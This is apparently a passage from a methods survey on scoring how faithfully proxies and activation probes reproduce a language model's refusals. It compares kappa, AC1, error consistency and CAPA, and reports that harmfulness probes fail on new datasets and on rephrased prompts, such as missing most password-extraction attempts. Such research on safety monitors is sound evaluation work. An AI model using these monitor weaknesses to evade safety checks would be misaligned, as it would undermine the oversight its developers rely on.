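None of these distances depends on whether the proxy and the model make the same decision to refuse or comply. A proxy that is off by 0.04 on every prompt can have a small average distance and still give the wrong label when the model's probability is close to 0.5.

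### Scores around a single prompt

Local fidelity measures how well a surrogate matches the model on variations of one input. This is the approach of LIME, a widely used explanation method. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) gives its objective as

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

LIME alters the input $x$ many times, runs the model $f$ on each version, and looks for a simple surrogate $g$ with a low value of $L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$. $L$ measures the mismatch between surrogate and model, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to versions close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalizes complexity in the surrogate.

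The weights can change the score a lot. Suppose a surrogate matches the model on five close variants of a prompt and fails on five distant ones. If all ten count equally, local agreement is 50%. If each distant variant counts a fifth as much as a close one, local agreement is 83%. Researchers who report local fidelity should therefore also report how they made the variants and how quickly the weights fall with distance.

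Researchers also disagree about which mismatch to measure. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) generates 50,000 synthetic inputs within a fixed radius and reports the root-mean-square error, roughly the typical gap between the surrogate's probabilities and the model's. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses $R^2$ on the generated data instead. The difference matters when the model refuses every variation of a prompt. A surrogate that always outputs "refuse" then has an error of zero, but this doesn't show what would change the decision. $R^2$ is undefined in this case because the model's output doesn't vary. Sampling closer to the decision boundary would produce some variation.

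*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) applies local fidelity to text generation. Its surrogate predicts how far the model's output moves when the prompt changes, and the score compares the predicted distances with the real ones. A surrogate could predict these distances well and still be a poor guide to whether the model refuses, because two refusals can differ a lot in wording, and a small change to an answer's opening can turn it into a refusal.

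High local fidelity near one prompt is also little evidence of fidelity near another. A surrogate that is accurate on prompts close to a question about fireworks may be useless on prompts close to one about computer viruses, so a high average over many local surrogates doesn't show that any one of them works in general.

### High fidelity can miss what the model learned

A surrogate can match most of a model's behaviour and still miss the part that made the model worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested this on regression tasks, where the model predicts a number. For each dataset, Eshbaugh fitted a linear model directly to the data as a baseline, trained a neural network on the same data, and then trained a linear surrogate to imitate the network. The "linearity score" measures the surrogate's fidelity as the $R^2$ between its predictions and the network's.

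Eshbaugh used the first task to check the method, with data generated from a wavy curve that the network fitted almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.98) but no straight line could fit. The linearity score was about zero, as it should be.

On the second dataset, which held medical insurance costs, the surrogate's fidelity to the network was 0.92. It still predicted the real costs less accurately than the linear baseline, which was built without the network. The surrogate's $R^2$ was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the baseline and 0.87 for the network.

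The 0.67 is surprisingly low. If the surrogate and the baseline were both the best possible linear fits on the same data, the surrogate could score below the baseline only if the network's own errors followed a linear pattern. A gap of 0.11 would mean that this pattern made up about 85% of the network's remaining error, and that a simple linear correction would raise the network's score from 0.87 to about 0.98. Training normally removes such easily corrected errors, so the surrogate probably wasn't the best linear fit on the test data. Regardless of this figure, a linear surrogate can't do better than the best linear model, so it could not reproduce the network's advantage over the baseline, yet it still scored 0.92 for fidelity.

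The third dataset was California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of the income range and tested them there and at both extremes. Fidelity was about 0.65 both in the middle and at the high end. The surrogate predicted prices much worse than the network in the middle, but better than the network at the high end. The fidelity score did not reflect the network's loss of accuracy at the high end.

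These results bear on refusals only by analogy. Eshbaugh tested linear surrogates of small networks on numerical data, and none of the tasks involved yes-or-no decisions. A safety proxy is also meant to match the model, including its mistakes, so worse performance on the real task isn't a defect. Still, for refusals too, the interesting part of a model's behaviour can probably be a small part of the total. Suppose a keyword rule matches a model on 97% of prompts. The other 3% could include every prompt on which the model answered a harmless question that contained an alarming word. The rule would then have high average fidelity but miss the very behaviour that distinguishes the model from a keyword filter. The study doesn't show how often this happens.

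### The price of a readable surrogate

A readable surrogate can usually represent fewer distinctions than the model makes. The decision tree that Munoz and colleagues use has three levels, so it checks at most three conditions for each input and sorts inputs into at most eight groups. Suppose a model refuses questions about weapons unless they concern history, fiction, law or safety. A three-level tree can check whether the prompt mentions a weapon, whether it is about history and whether it is fiction. It has no level left to check for law or safety, so it outputs "refuse" for legal questions about weapons that the model answers. A deeper tree would fix this but be harder to read.

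In LIME's objective, the term $\Omega$ penalises complexity. A large penalty leads to a surrogate with fewer features, even if another one would match the model better. Low fidelity in a readable surrogate may therefore mean that the model's behaviour is complicated, that the penalty was too strong, or both. One way to find out is to fit surrogates of several sizes and report the fidelity of each.

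Munoz and colleagues score the loss of task performance separately, as the gap between the model's and the surrogate's accuracies divided by the average of the two. A gap of zero doesn't imply high fidelity. If the model and surrogate are each right on 90% of inputs but wrong on different ones, the gap is zero and they agree on only 80%.

Seppäläinen and colleagues try to preserve more fidelity by using several simple surrogates instead of one. They pick a small subset from a large set of local explanations, and report that as few as five can imitate the original model well on many problems. One of their measures is coverage, the share of inputs for which at least one surrogate in the subset comes close to the model's output. Coverage works less well for yes-or-no decisions. A set containing only "always refuse" and "always comply" covers every prompt, because one of the two is always right.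 Coverage therefore needs a second score that measures whether the user can pick the right surrogate for a new prompt before seeing the model's answer.

### How researchers report these scores

The review by Dembinsky and colleagues covers 362 publications that introduced or modified a measure of explanation quality, and sorts these measures into 41 groups. The measures most often assess fidelity, but the review finds no accepted way to measure it. Few measures of any kind set a threshold for a good score. A fidelity of 90% therefore has no agreed meaning, and the review recommends comparing scores with those of naive or random explanations. In the 1,000-prompt example, that comparison would have shown that the 95% score was misleading.

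Dembinsky and colleagues also warn about circularity. Researchers often build a surrogate by maximising its agreement with the model, then present the same agreement as evidence that the surrogate is good. Testing on new prompts shows whether the surrogate has merely memorised its training set, but it doesn't help if the score is a poor measure. A surrogate trained for raw agreement on mostly harmless prompts can score well on similar new prompts by rarely flagging anything.

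The review also recommends comparing a surrogate with a readable model trained directly on the data, as Eshbaugh did. The equivalent for a safety proxy is a classifier of the same type trained only on harm labels. If that classifier agrees with the target model on 96% of prompts and the proxy agrees on 97%, most of the proxy's score could come from recognising harmful prompts. Only the extra percentage point is clear evidence that the proxy learned something specific to the target model.

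Most of this work compares outputs. For surrogate models, the review lists 34 publications that proposed a way to compare a surrogate's outputs with the original's, and only three that proposed a way to compare how the two models reach their outputs. These counts cover new proposals, not how often researchers use each method, so they may exaggerate the imbalance. The three methods compare which input features matter most to each model, or which small changes to an input would flip each model's decision, but they don't examine the model's internals.

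## Agreement beyond chance, and which chance is meant

In the 1,000-prompt table, the proxy agrees with the model on 95% of prompts, but so does a proxy that never flags anything. Chance-corrected scores correct for this by subtracting the agreement two raters would reach by chance. Statisticians disagree about how to calculate chance agreement, and their scores for this table range from 0.42 to 0.95.

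### Cohen's kappa

Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, show that the best-known scores share one form:

$$\frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

$A_o$ is the observed, or raw, agreement, and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is this pair of raters' gain over chance, and the denominator is the largest gain any pair could achieve. Perfect agreement scores 1, chance agreement scores 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative score.

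For Cohen's kappa, published in 1960, "chance" means two raters who keep their own refusal rates but decide independently of each other. If the model refuses a share $r_m$ of prompts and the proxy flags a share $r_p$, then

$$A_e = r_m r_p + (1 - r_m)(1 - r_p)$$

In the table, the model refuses 5% of prompts and the proxy flags 4%, so $A_e$ is 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.914. Kappa is then

$$\kappa = \frac{0.95 - 0.914}{1 - 0.914} \approx 0.42$$

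The proxy that never flags has an expected agreement of 0.95, equal to its observed agreement, so its kappa is 0.

Expected agreement can be very high when one decision is rare. Artstein and Poesio describe two people sorting utterances, 95% of which belong to one category. The two would agree on 90.5% by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is below chance.

### Other definitions of chance

Scott's pi, from 1955, uses the average of the two raters' refusal rates for both raters. In the table that average is 4.5%, and pi is also 0.42. Pi and kappa differ noticeably only when the two raters' rates are far apart, and pi is never higher than kappa.

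Krippendorff's alpha is similar to pi but is calculated from disagreement, and it lets the researcher weight some disagreements more heavily than others. This could be useful with three labels, since confusing a refusal with full compliance is a bigger mistake than confusing it with partial help. With two labels and 1,000 prompts, alpha is almost identical to pi. Artstein and Poesio favour weighted scores for many tasks, but warn that weighting makes the result harder to interpret.

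An older score, S, assumes that chance picks each category with equal probability. With two categories, $A_e$ is 0.5, and the table's proxy scores 0.90. Artstein and Poesio point out that adding categories that nobody uses raises S. For example, an unused "partial refusal" label would raise the proxy's score from 0.90 to 0.925.

The Matthews correlation has no explicit chance term. It is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ones and zeros, one for the proxy's decisions and one for the model's. With $a$ prompts that both refuse, $d$ that both answer, and $b$ and $c$ for the two kinds of disagreement,

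$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)(d+b)(d+c)}}$$

For the table this is 18,000 / 42,708, or 0.42. It equals kappa exactly when the proxy and the model refuse equally often.

The outlier is AC1, which Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed as a replacement for kappa. Gwet assumes that raters guess on some items and are certain, and correct, about the rest. Chance agreement then requires that at least one rater guesses and that the two answers match. If a guess is a fair coin flip, the answers match half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the ratings split. With $\bar{r}$ for the average refusal rate, the estimate is $4\bar{r}(1-\bar{r})$, which is 1 for an even split and close to 0 for a very uneven one. Multiplying by one half gives

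$$A_e = 2\bar{r}(1-\bar{r})$$

In the table, $\bar{r}$ is 0.045, so $A_e$ is only 0.086 and AC1 is 0.95.

| Score | Chance agreement for the table's proxy | Table's proxy | Proxy that never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.914 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Pi and alpha | 0.914 | 0.42 | −0.03 |
| Matthews correlation | none | 0.42 | undefined |
| S | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AC1 | 0.086 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The values 0.914 and 0.086 add up to 1 because they are the probabilities that two independent raters with the same refusal rate agree and disagree, respectively. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that AC1's chance term, $2\bar{r}(1-\bar{r})$, is the probability of *disagreement*. AC1 therefore subtracts very little where kappa subtracts most.

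AC1 also fails to separate the two proxies. To three decimal places, the proxy that never flags a prompt scores 0.947, and the proxy that finds 20 of the 50 refusals scores 0.945. A proxy that flagged 40 prompts at random would still score about 0.91. Gwet's estimate of chance agreement assumes that a rater who guesses is equally likely to pick either label, so it doesn't account for a rater who guesses "comply" almost every time.

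### How the refusal rate changes kappa

Suppose a proxy flags 90% of the prompts that the model refuses and clears 95% of the prompts that it answers. If these two rates stay fixed while the share of refused prompts falls, the scores change like this:

| Share of prompts the model refuses | Raw agreement | Share of flags that are correct | Kappa | Matthews correlation | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
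| 50% | 92.5% | 95% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 94.5% | 67% | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 2% | 94.9% | 27% | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.94 |

Raw agreement and AC1 rise while kappa falls by more than half. In the last row, the model refuses 20 of 1,000 prompts. The proxy flags 18 of those 20, but it also flags 49 of the 980 prompts that the model answered.

Kappa can vary widely at the same level of raw agreement, depending on how the joint ratings divide between "yes" and "no". *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Their kappa was only 0.18, because 52 of the 53 were joint "yes" ratings. With 27 joint "yes" and 26 joint "no" ratings instead, kappa rose to 0.77.

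Critics see this as a defect. Gwet works through a case in which each rater is equally accurate on both categories and the raters' errors are independent. Their raw agreement is then the same whatever the mix of cases, but kappa falls to 0 as one category disappears. The raters are no less accurate, so the critics conclude that the score is at fault. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* adds that raters may put most cases in one category because they correctly recognise that most cases belong there, and objects that kappa can't reflect this expertise. The same objection could apply when a safety proxy correctly clears many harmless prompts.

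Gwet ran simulations in which 95% of cases belonged to one category and each rater guessed 5% of the time. Kappa was on average 32% to 39% below the "true" reliability, and AC1 was less than 1% below it. Vach and Gerke reply that Gwet defined this true value within the same framework that produced AC1, so it isn't surprising that AC1 comes closer to it.

Defenders of kappa think it should fall as one category becomes rarer. Vach and Gerke argue that high raw agreement is then easier to reach, so the same agreement is weaker evidence. In their example, two raters each put 90% of cases in the same category and agree on 80% of cases. That is the lowest agreement possible at those rates, since the raters never assign the rarer category to the same case. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

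In Gwet's main example, two raters classify 125 people and agree on 94.4% of them. One rater gives two people a negative rating and the other gives five, with no overlap. Pi is about −0.03, which Gwet calls the opposite of what intuition suggests. But if the negative rating were a refusal, the proxy would miss every refusal, so a score near zero seems right.

For safety proxies, kappa's defenders have the better case. Its fall from 0.85 to 0.40 reflects a real change for anyone using the proxy, because most of the proxy's flags are now wrong. AC1 doesn't reflect that change. But the critics are right that kappa is a poor way to compare proxies tested on different prompts, since the same proxy could score 0.85 on a balanced set and 0.40 on live traffic.

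Uebersax (1987), in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, treats the refusal-rate problem as part of a wider problem, which is that very different ways of deciding can produce the same kappa. In one of his models, 80% of cases are clear to both raters, who guess on the rest in proportion to how common each category is. Kappa is then 0.80 for any mix of cases. In another model, each rater independently gets 80% of cases right, and kappa is 0.36 on a balanced set and 0.17 when 10% of cases are positive. A researcher therefore can't infer how the raters decided from kappa alone. Uebersax accepts that kappa can show that raters aren't just guessing, but thinks this is rarely what anyone needs to know.

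One remedy is to report separate scores for positive and negative ratings, which *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends and calls "specific agreement". For two-way labels, these are the two F1 scores from earlier, one for refusals and one for compliance. The refusal score still falls when refusals are rare. The share of refusals caught and the share of answered prompts wrongly flagged don't depend on how common refusals are, as long as the prompts within each group stay similar. But the prompts may differ between test sets. For example, the refused prompts in one set could be requests for bomb instructions, while those in another are ambiguous medical questions.

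### Separating discrimination from the threshold

A proxy can have a low kappa because it doesn't distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, or because it flags too many or too few prompts. Signal detection theory separates these causes. It treats the proxy as giving each prompt a score and flagging prompts that score above a threshold. It assumes that the scores of refused and answered prompts form two bell curves with the same spread.

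Let $H$ be the hit rate, the share of the model's refusals that the proxy flags, and $F$ the false-alarm rate, the share of answered prompts that it flags. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.975) \approx 1.96$. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The first quantity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in units of their spread. It is 0 if the proxy doesn't separate the groups. The criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive $c$ means that the proxy is biased against flagging, and a negative $c$ means that it flags too readily.

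In the 1,000-prompt table, $H$ is 20/50 and $F$ is 20/950, so d′ is 1.78 and $c$ is 1.14. The proxy discriminates somewhat, but its threshold is very high. Moving the threshold to the midpoint would catch 81% of refusals instead of 40%, but would also flag 19% of answered prompts. Raw agreement would drop from 95% to 81% and kappa from 0.42 to 0.24, though d′ would still be 1.78. The better threshold depends on whether a missed refusal or a false alarm is worse.

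The proxy that catches 90% of refusals and clears 95% of compliances has a d′ of 2.93 and a $c$ of 0.18. Both values are the same in every row of the earlier comparison, so d′ is suitable for comparing results across test sets with different refusal rates. Researchers also use d′ to score models' predictions of their own refusals.

d′ assumes the equal bell curves, and if they fit the data poorly, it will change somewhat with the threshold. d′ is also infinite if the proxy catches every refusal or never raises a false alarm. Researchers usually avoid this by adding a small amount to each count, which can change d′ a lot when a test set has only a few refusals.

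### Agreement that comes from recognising harm

None of these scores corrects for the agreement a proxy gets from recognising harmful prompts alone. On a test set of 500 harmless and 500 harmful prompts, the proxy and the model might each match the human harm labels 95% of the time and agree with each other on 92% of prompts. If each refuses half the prompts, the agreement expected by chance is 50% and kappa is 0.84, which looks high.

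But two raters who each match the labels 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of prompts even if their errors are independent, because both match the label on 0.95 × 0.95 of prompts and both depart from it on 0.05 × 0.05. The proxy's agreement with the model is only 1.5 percentage points higher. On the 50 prompts where the model departs from the harm labels, by answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one, the proxy matches the model on only 10, compared with the 2.5 expected from independent errors.

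Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed a score for this kind of question, called error consistency. They wanted to know whether image-recognition networks and people make mistakes on the same pictures. For two raters with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$,

$$\kappa_{\text{err}} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

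where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items that both get right or both get wrong. In the example,

$$\kappa_{\text{err}} = \frac{0.92 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.16$$

With two possible decisions, the proxy and the model are both right or both wrong exactly when they decide the same thing. So $c_{\text{obs}}$ is raw agreement, and error consistency differs from kappa only in its definition of chance. Kappa defines chance as the agreement expected from independent raters with the same refusal rates as the proxy and the model, while error consistency uses independent raters with the same accuracies against harm labels. Here, switching from kappa to error consistency lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.16.

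Geirhos and colleagues tested 16 networks and found that they were more consistent with one another than people were with one another on all three kinds of altered picture. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero for line drawings and for pictures with the texture of one object and the shape of another. Low consistency is evidence against a shared strategy, but systems with different strategies can still be highly consistent. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting algorithms that work differently but always give the same output.

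Wrong harm labels can raise error consistency. In the example, 10 wrong labels would account for all 10 shared "errors" if the proxy and the model had both decided those prompts correctly. A researcher should therefore check the prompts behind the shared errors by hand, which is feasible because there are so few.

The small number of errors also makes the score noisy. On 100 prompts, the same rates would give the proxy and the model five errors each, with one in common. Independent raters would share at least one error about 23% of the time, so a score of 0.16 would mean very little. On 1,000 prompts, the proxy and the model would have 10 errors in common, and independent raters would share at least that many less than 0.1% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues recommend simulating independent raters to find the range of scores that chance could produce, because a commonly used formula for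 kappa's confidence interval is wrong.

The score also needs a ceiling. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 vision models with ten people at recognising objects from silhouettes, and used the average error consistency between pairs of people as the ceiling. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the people, only four matched the ceiling, and the other 30 reached a median of 78% of it. For a language model, the natural ceiling is the error consistency between separate runs of the same model on the same prompts. If two runs of the target model score only 0.6 with each other, a proxy that scores 0.5 is close to the ceiling.

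### What CAPA adds

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extend error consistency to language models with a score called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). They criticize error consistency for counting two different wrong answers as agreement and for ignoring how confident each model is.

CAPA keeps the same fraction but changes both terms. With $K$ possible labels and $n$ prompts,

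$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_1(k \mid x)\, p_2(k \mid x)$$

$$c^{p}_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{K-1}$$

Here $p_1(k \mid x)$ is the probability the first model gives to label $k$ on prompt $x$, and $\bar{p}_1$ is the average probability it gives to the correct label. The observed term is how often the two models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its probabilities. The expected term spreads each model's wrong answers evenly over the $K-1$ incorrect labels.

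If there are two labels and each model puts all its probability on one of them, CAPA reduces to error consistency. The observed term becomes the share of prompts with the same decision, $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ become the two accuracies, and $K-1$ is 1. CAPA therefore gives the same value as error consistency for a proxy that outputs only "refuse" or "comply" and is tested against one recorded decision per prompt.

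CAPA does help when there are three labels. Suppose the correct response to a prompt is partial help, but the model complies fully and the proxy predicts a refusal. Error consistency counts this as agreement because both are wrong, while CAPA doesn't. Using CAPA this way requires labels for the correct response to each prompt, which people may dispute more than whether the prompt is harmful.

Using probabilities is less clearly an improvement for measuring fidelity. Goel and colleagues motivate it with two pairs of models. In the first pair, the models give one label probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, so their top labels differ. In the second, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.51, so the top labels match. CAPA's observed agreement is 0.50 for the first pair and 0.51 for the second. This removes the sharp difference that comparing top labels creates, but it still doesn't give the closer pair a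 higher score.

For the same reason, an exact copy can get a low CAPA. Suppose a model gives the correct decision a probability of 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.5 on the other half, and a proxy reproduces these probabilities exactly. Observed agreement is 0.66, expected agreement is 0.58, and CAPA is 0.19. Anyone who uses CAPA with probabilities should also report the model's CAPA with itself, which is the score an exact copy would get. The squared Hellinger distance avoids this problem but doesn't correct for accuracy.

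### A series of baselines

Each of these corrections in effect compares the proxy with an alternative that uses less information about the model. Researchers can make this comparison more directly by scoring the alternatives on the same test set.

The least informed baseline gives the same answer to every prompt. When refusals are rare, its raw agreement is harder to beat than that of the independent raters kappa uses to define chance. In the 1,000-prompt table, always answering "comply" agrees with the model on 95% of prompts, while independent raters with the same refusal rates would agree on 91.4%. A proxy that also flags 40 prompts but has 93% agreement would have a kappa of 0.19, so it would beat kappa's chance level but agree with the model less often than a constant "comply" does.

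A more demanding baseline is a harm classifier trained without the target model's decisions. Another language model's decisions are an even more demanding baseline, because two safety-trained models may share unusual behaviors, such as refusing harmless questions that contain alarming words.

The mixed test set from earlier shows how the scores treat these baselines. The target model refuses 10 of the 500 harmless prompts and 480 of the 500 harmful ones, so it differs from the harm labels on 30 prompts. In this invented comparison, the other model and the proxy each refuse the same number of each kind, so each also differs from the labels on 30 prompts. The other model shares 12 of those prompts with the target, and the proxy shares 20.

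| Compared with the target model | Raw agreement | Kappa | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "comply" | 51.0% | 0 | 0.02 |
| Independent rater, same refusal rate | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect harm classifier | 97.0% | 0.94 | 0 |
| Another language model | 96.4% | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Proxy | 98.0% | 0.96 | 0.66 |

Kappa is nearly the same for the last three rows and ranks the harm classifier above the other language model, while error consistency clearly separates the three. Computing kappa separately on the harmful and harmless prompts would also show that the harm classifier only recognises harm. It flags every harmful prompt and no harmless one, so its answer is constant within each half and its kappa there is 0. Its d′ on the whole set is 3.8, so d′, like kappa on the whole set, doesn't correct for recognising harm.

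The other language model can also be used to test whether the proxy is specific to its target. A faithful proxy should match its own model better than it matches other models. The most informative prompts are those on which the two models decide differently, because a two-way proxy must match exactly one of them each time. The example has 36 such prompts. Suppose the proxy agrees with its own model on 98% of the full set and with the other model on 97%. It must then have matched its own model on 23 of the 36. A proxy equally likely to match either model would do at least that well about 7% of the time, so despite the 98% agreement, there is only weak evidence that the proxy is specific to its target. A larger set of prompts on which the models differ would give a clearer answer.

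Random variation can distort this test. If the target model's decisions vary more between runs than the other model's, even a good proxy may match the other model more often. Using the majority decision from many runs of each model reduces this problem.

Comparing a proxy's agreement with its target against its agreement with another model is a harder test when the other model is a smaller version of the target, which is likely to behave more like the target than another company's model would. The test may also be getting harder in general. Goel and colleagues found that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. They measured this on questions with known answers, so it may not hold for refusals. If it does, a proxy for one new model will tend to match other new models too, and high agreement with its target will be weaker evidence that it captured anything specific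 to that target.

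## What agreement on ordinary prompts shows, and how it changes on new datasets

Proxies often agree closely with their target models on ordinary prompts. For example, *Targeting Alignment* (Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues, 2025) found that classifiers built from part of a language model can match its refusals with an F1 above 0.80. It is less clear how much of this agreement holds on new datasets. Prompts in one dataset tend to share a format and style, so a proxy can do well on other prompts from the same dataset just by learning the style. Much of the research on this uses probes that predict harm labels, so it bears on fidelity only indirectly.

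### Probes that fail on unfamiliar prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes on seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier on the last layer's activations at the last token of each prompt to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The harmful prompts came from seven public datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and the harmless ones from four, including Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions.

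Accuracy was above 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. Wang and colleagues then trained probes on Alpaca plus one harmful dataset and tested them on three datasets not used in training. The ranges below cover all seven models.

| Harmful training set | Accuracy on training datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
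| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

In the worst case, a probe on Gemma 3 27B fell from 99.4% to 0.0% on HarmBench, meaning it classified every harmful prompt as harmless. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain this, because on six of the seven models, the probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the HarmBench ones. One possible reason is that ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca and HarmBench mostly contain instructions, so a probe could separate its two training sets by treating questions as harmful.

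Further experiments also suggest that the probes relied on wording. Classifiers that only counted words and short word sequences were 84% to 100% accurate on the training datasets, and mostly above 95%. Wording was therefore enough to reach a high score, though the probes could have reached theirs another way.

Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by having GPT-4o remove the harm from prompts but keep their sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing of the rewritten AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, the probes flagged at most 17%. Rephrasing the harmful originals in the same way would be a useful further test, because a probe that missed those too would clearly depend on phrasing. The probes also reacted to single words, flagging 40% to 80% of the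 harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a Python process.

Using a different layer or type of classifier did not fix the problem. But when Wang and colleagues directly asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. The models could therefore recognise harm that the probes missed.

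### What this implies for fidelity

Wang and colleagues scored their probes against harm labels, not the models' own decisions, so none of these numbers measures fidelity. The probe that flagged nothing in HarmBench agrees with Gemma only when Gemma answers, so its raw agreement there equals the share of prompts Gemma answers, which could be high or low.

The rewritten prompts are easier to interpret because a chat model would presumably answer nearly all requests like the one about bread. A probe that flags three quarters of them therefore probably disagrees with the model on about that many.

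The same weakness could affect probes trained on refusals. If a model refuses every AdvBench prompt and answers every Alpaca prompt, its decisions match the harm labels exactly, so training on the decisions gives the same probe as training on the labels. The probe that Yin and colleagues trained on AdvBench refusals and everyday conversations is close to this case.

Two results also suggest that probes trained on harm labels don't depend on a model's refusal training. Wang and colleagues got similar accuracy from base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to later models built from them, including the developers' chat versions. Tsatsos measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful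 prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. Between the base models and the later ones, AUC changed by at most 0.027 on XSTest and 0.053 on a second test set.

A probe that works equally well before and after a model learns to refuse is probably detecting a property of the prompt. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, as described in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026).

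To measure fidelity on new datasets, a researcher would first run the target model several times on every prompt and record its decisions. They would then train two probes on the same activations, one to predict the decisions and one to predict harm labels, and score both against the model's decisions on a dataset not used to train either probe. If the decision probe did no better than the harm probe, its agreement with the model could come entirely from detecting harm.

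*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, with 25 answers to each from the target model. It takes its prompt-level training labels from these answers, using only prompts on which at least 80% of the answers were clear refusals or clear compliance. But it splits the prompts into training and test sets at random, so the test set isn't a new dataset.

### Results with more varied training data

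Wang and colleagues trained each probe on only two datasets, and a wider mix seems to help. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of harmless prompts, harmful requests and attacks. Fomin left out each dataset in turn, trained a probe on the other 17, and tested it on the one left out. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench prompts and 42.8% of HarmBench prompts. On the same model, Wang and colleagues' probes caught at most 41.7% and 29.0%. The studies differ in other ways, but the variety of training data probably explains some of the improvement.

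New datasets were still much harder than familiar ones. On Llama, AUC was 0.996 when Fomin split the prompts at random and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. Across four models, the gap was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. The drop didn't appear on the official test sets that some datasets provide, where AUC was 0.997, because those prompts come from the same source as the training prompts.

Fomin could identify a prompt's dataset from the model's activations 89% of the time. Eleven of the 17 datasets used in the final test were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset was often enough to know the label. This can't be the whole cause of the gap, because there was also a gap of 12.5 points on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. Disabling 14 features that seemed tied to particular datasets changed AUC by only 0.1 points, and seven standard remedies did not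 close the gap.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, ran a similar test with 13 datasets on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B. They ranked the malicious prompts from each dataset against one shared pool of harmless prompts. AUC was at least 0.98 on AdvBench and 0.81 to 0.89 on HarmBench, although the probes had not been trained on either dataset.

David and Fomin then added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign. They recorded the activations at the end of this instruction and removed the instruction before the model answered. On Llama, this raised the average AUC by 3.8 points. An instruction that offered only the meaningless labels "A" and "B" raised it by 3.6, so most of the gain in ranking came from asking for a classification, whatever the labels. The gains were smaller on Qwen, where the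 probe already did well. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects real harmfulness, and they tested only chat-style prompts.

A probe with a high AUC can still miss most attacks when few false positives are allowed. On Qwen, the probe with the malicious-or-benign instruction had an AUC of 0.90 on Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to make a model reveal a password. But with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, it detected only 0.5% of the attempts. The instruction also makes the probe harder to interpret as a proxy for refusal, because how the model classifies a message could differ from how it responds to it.

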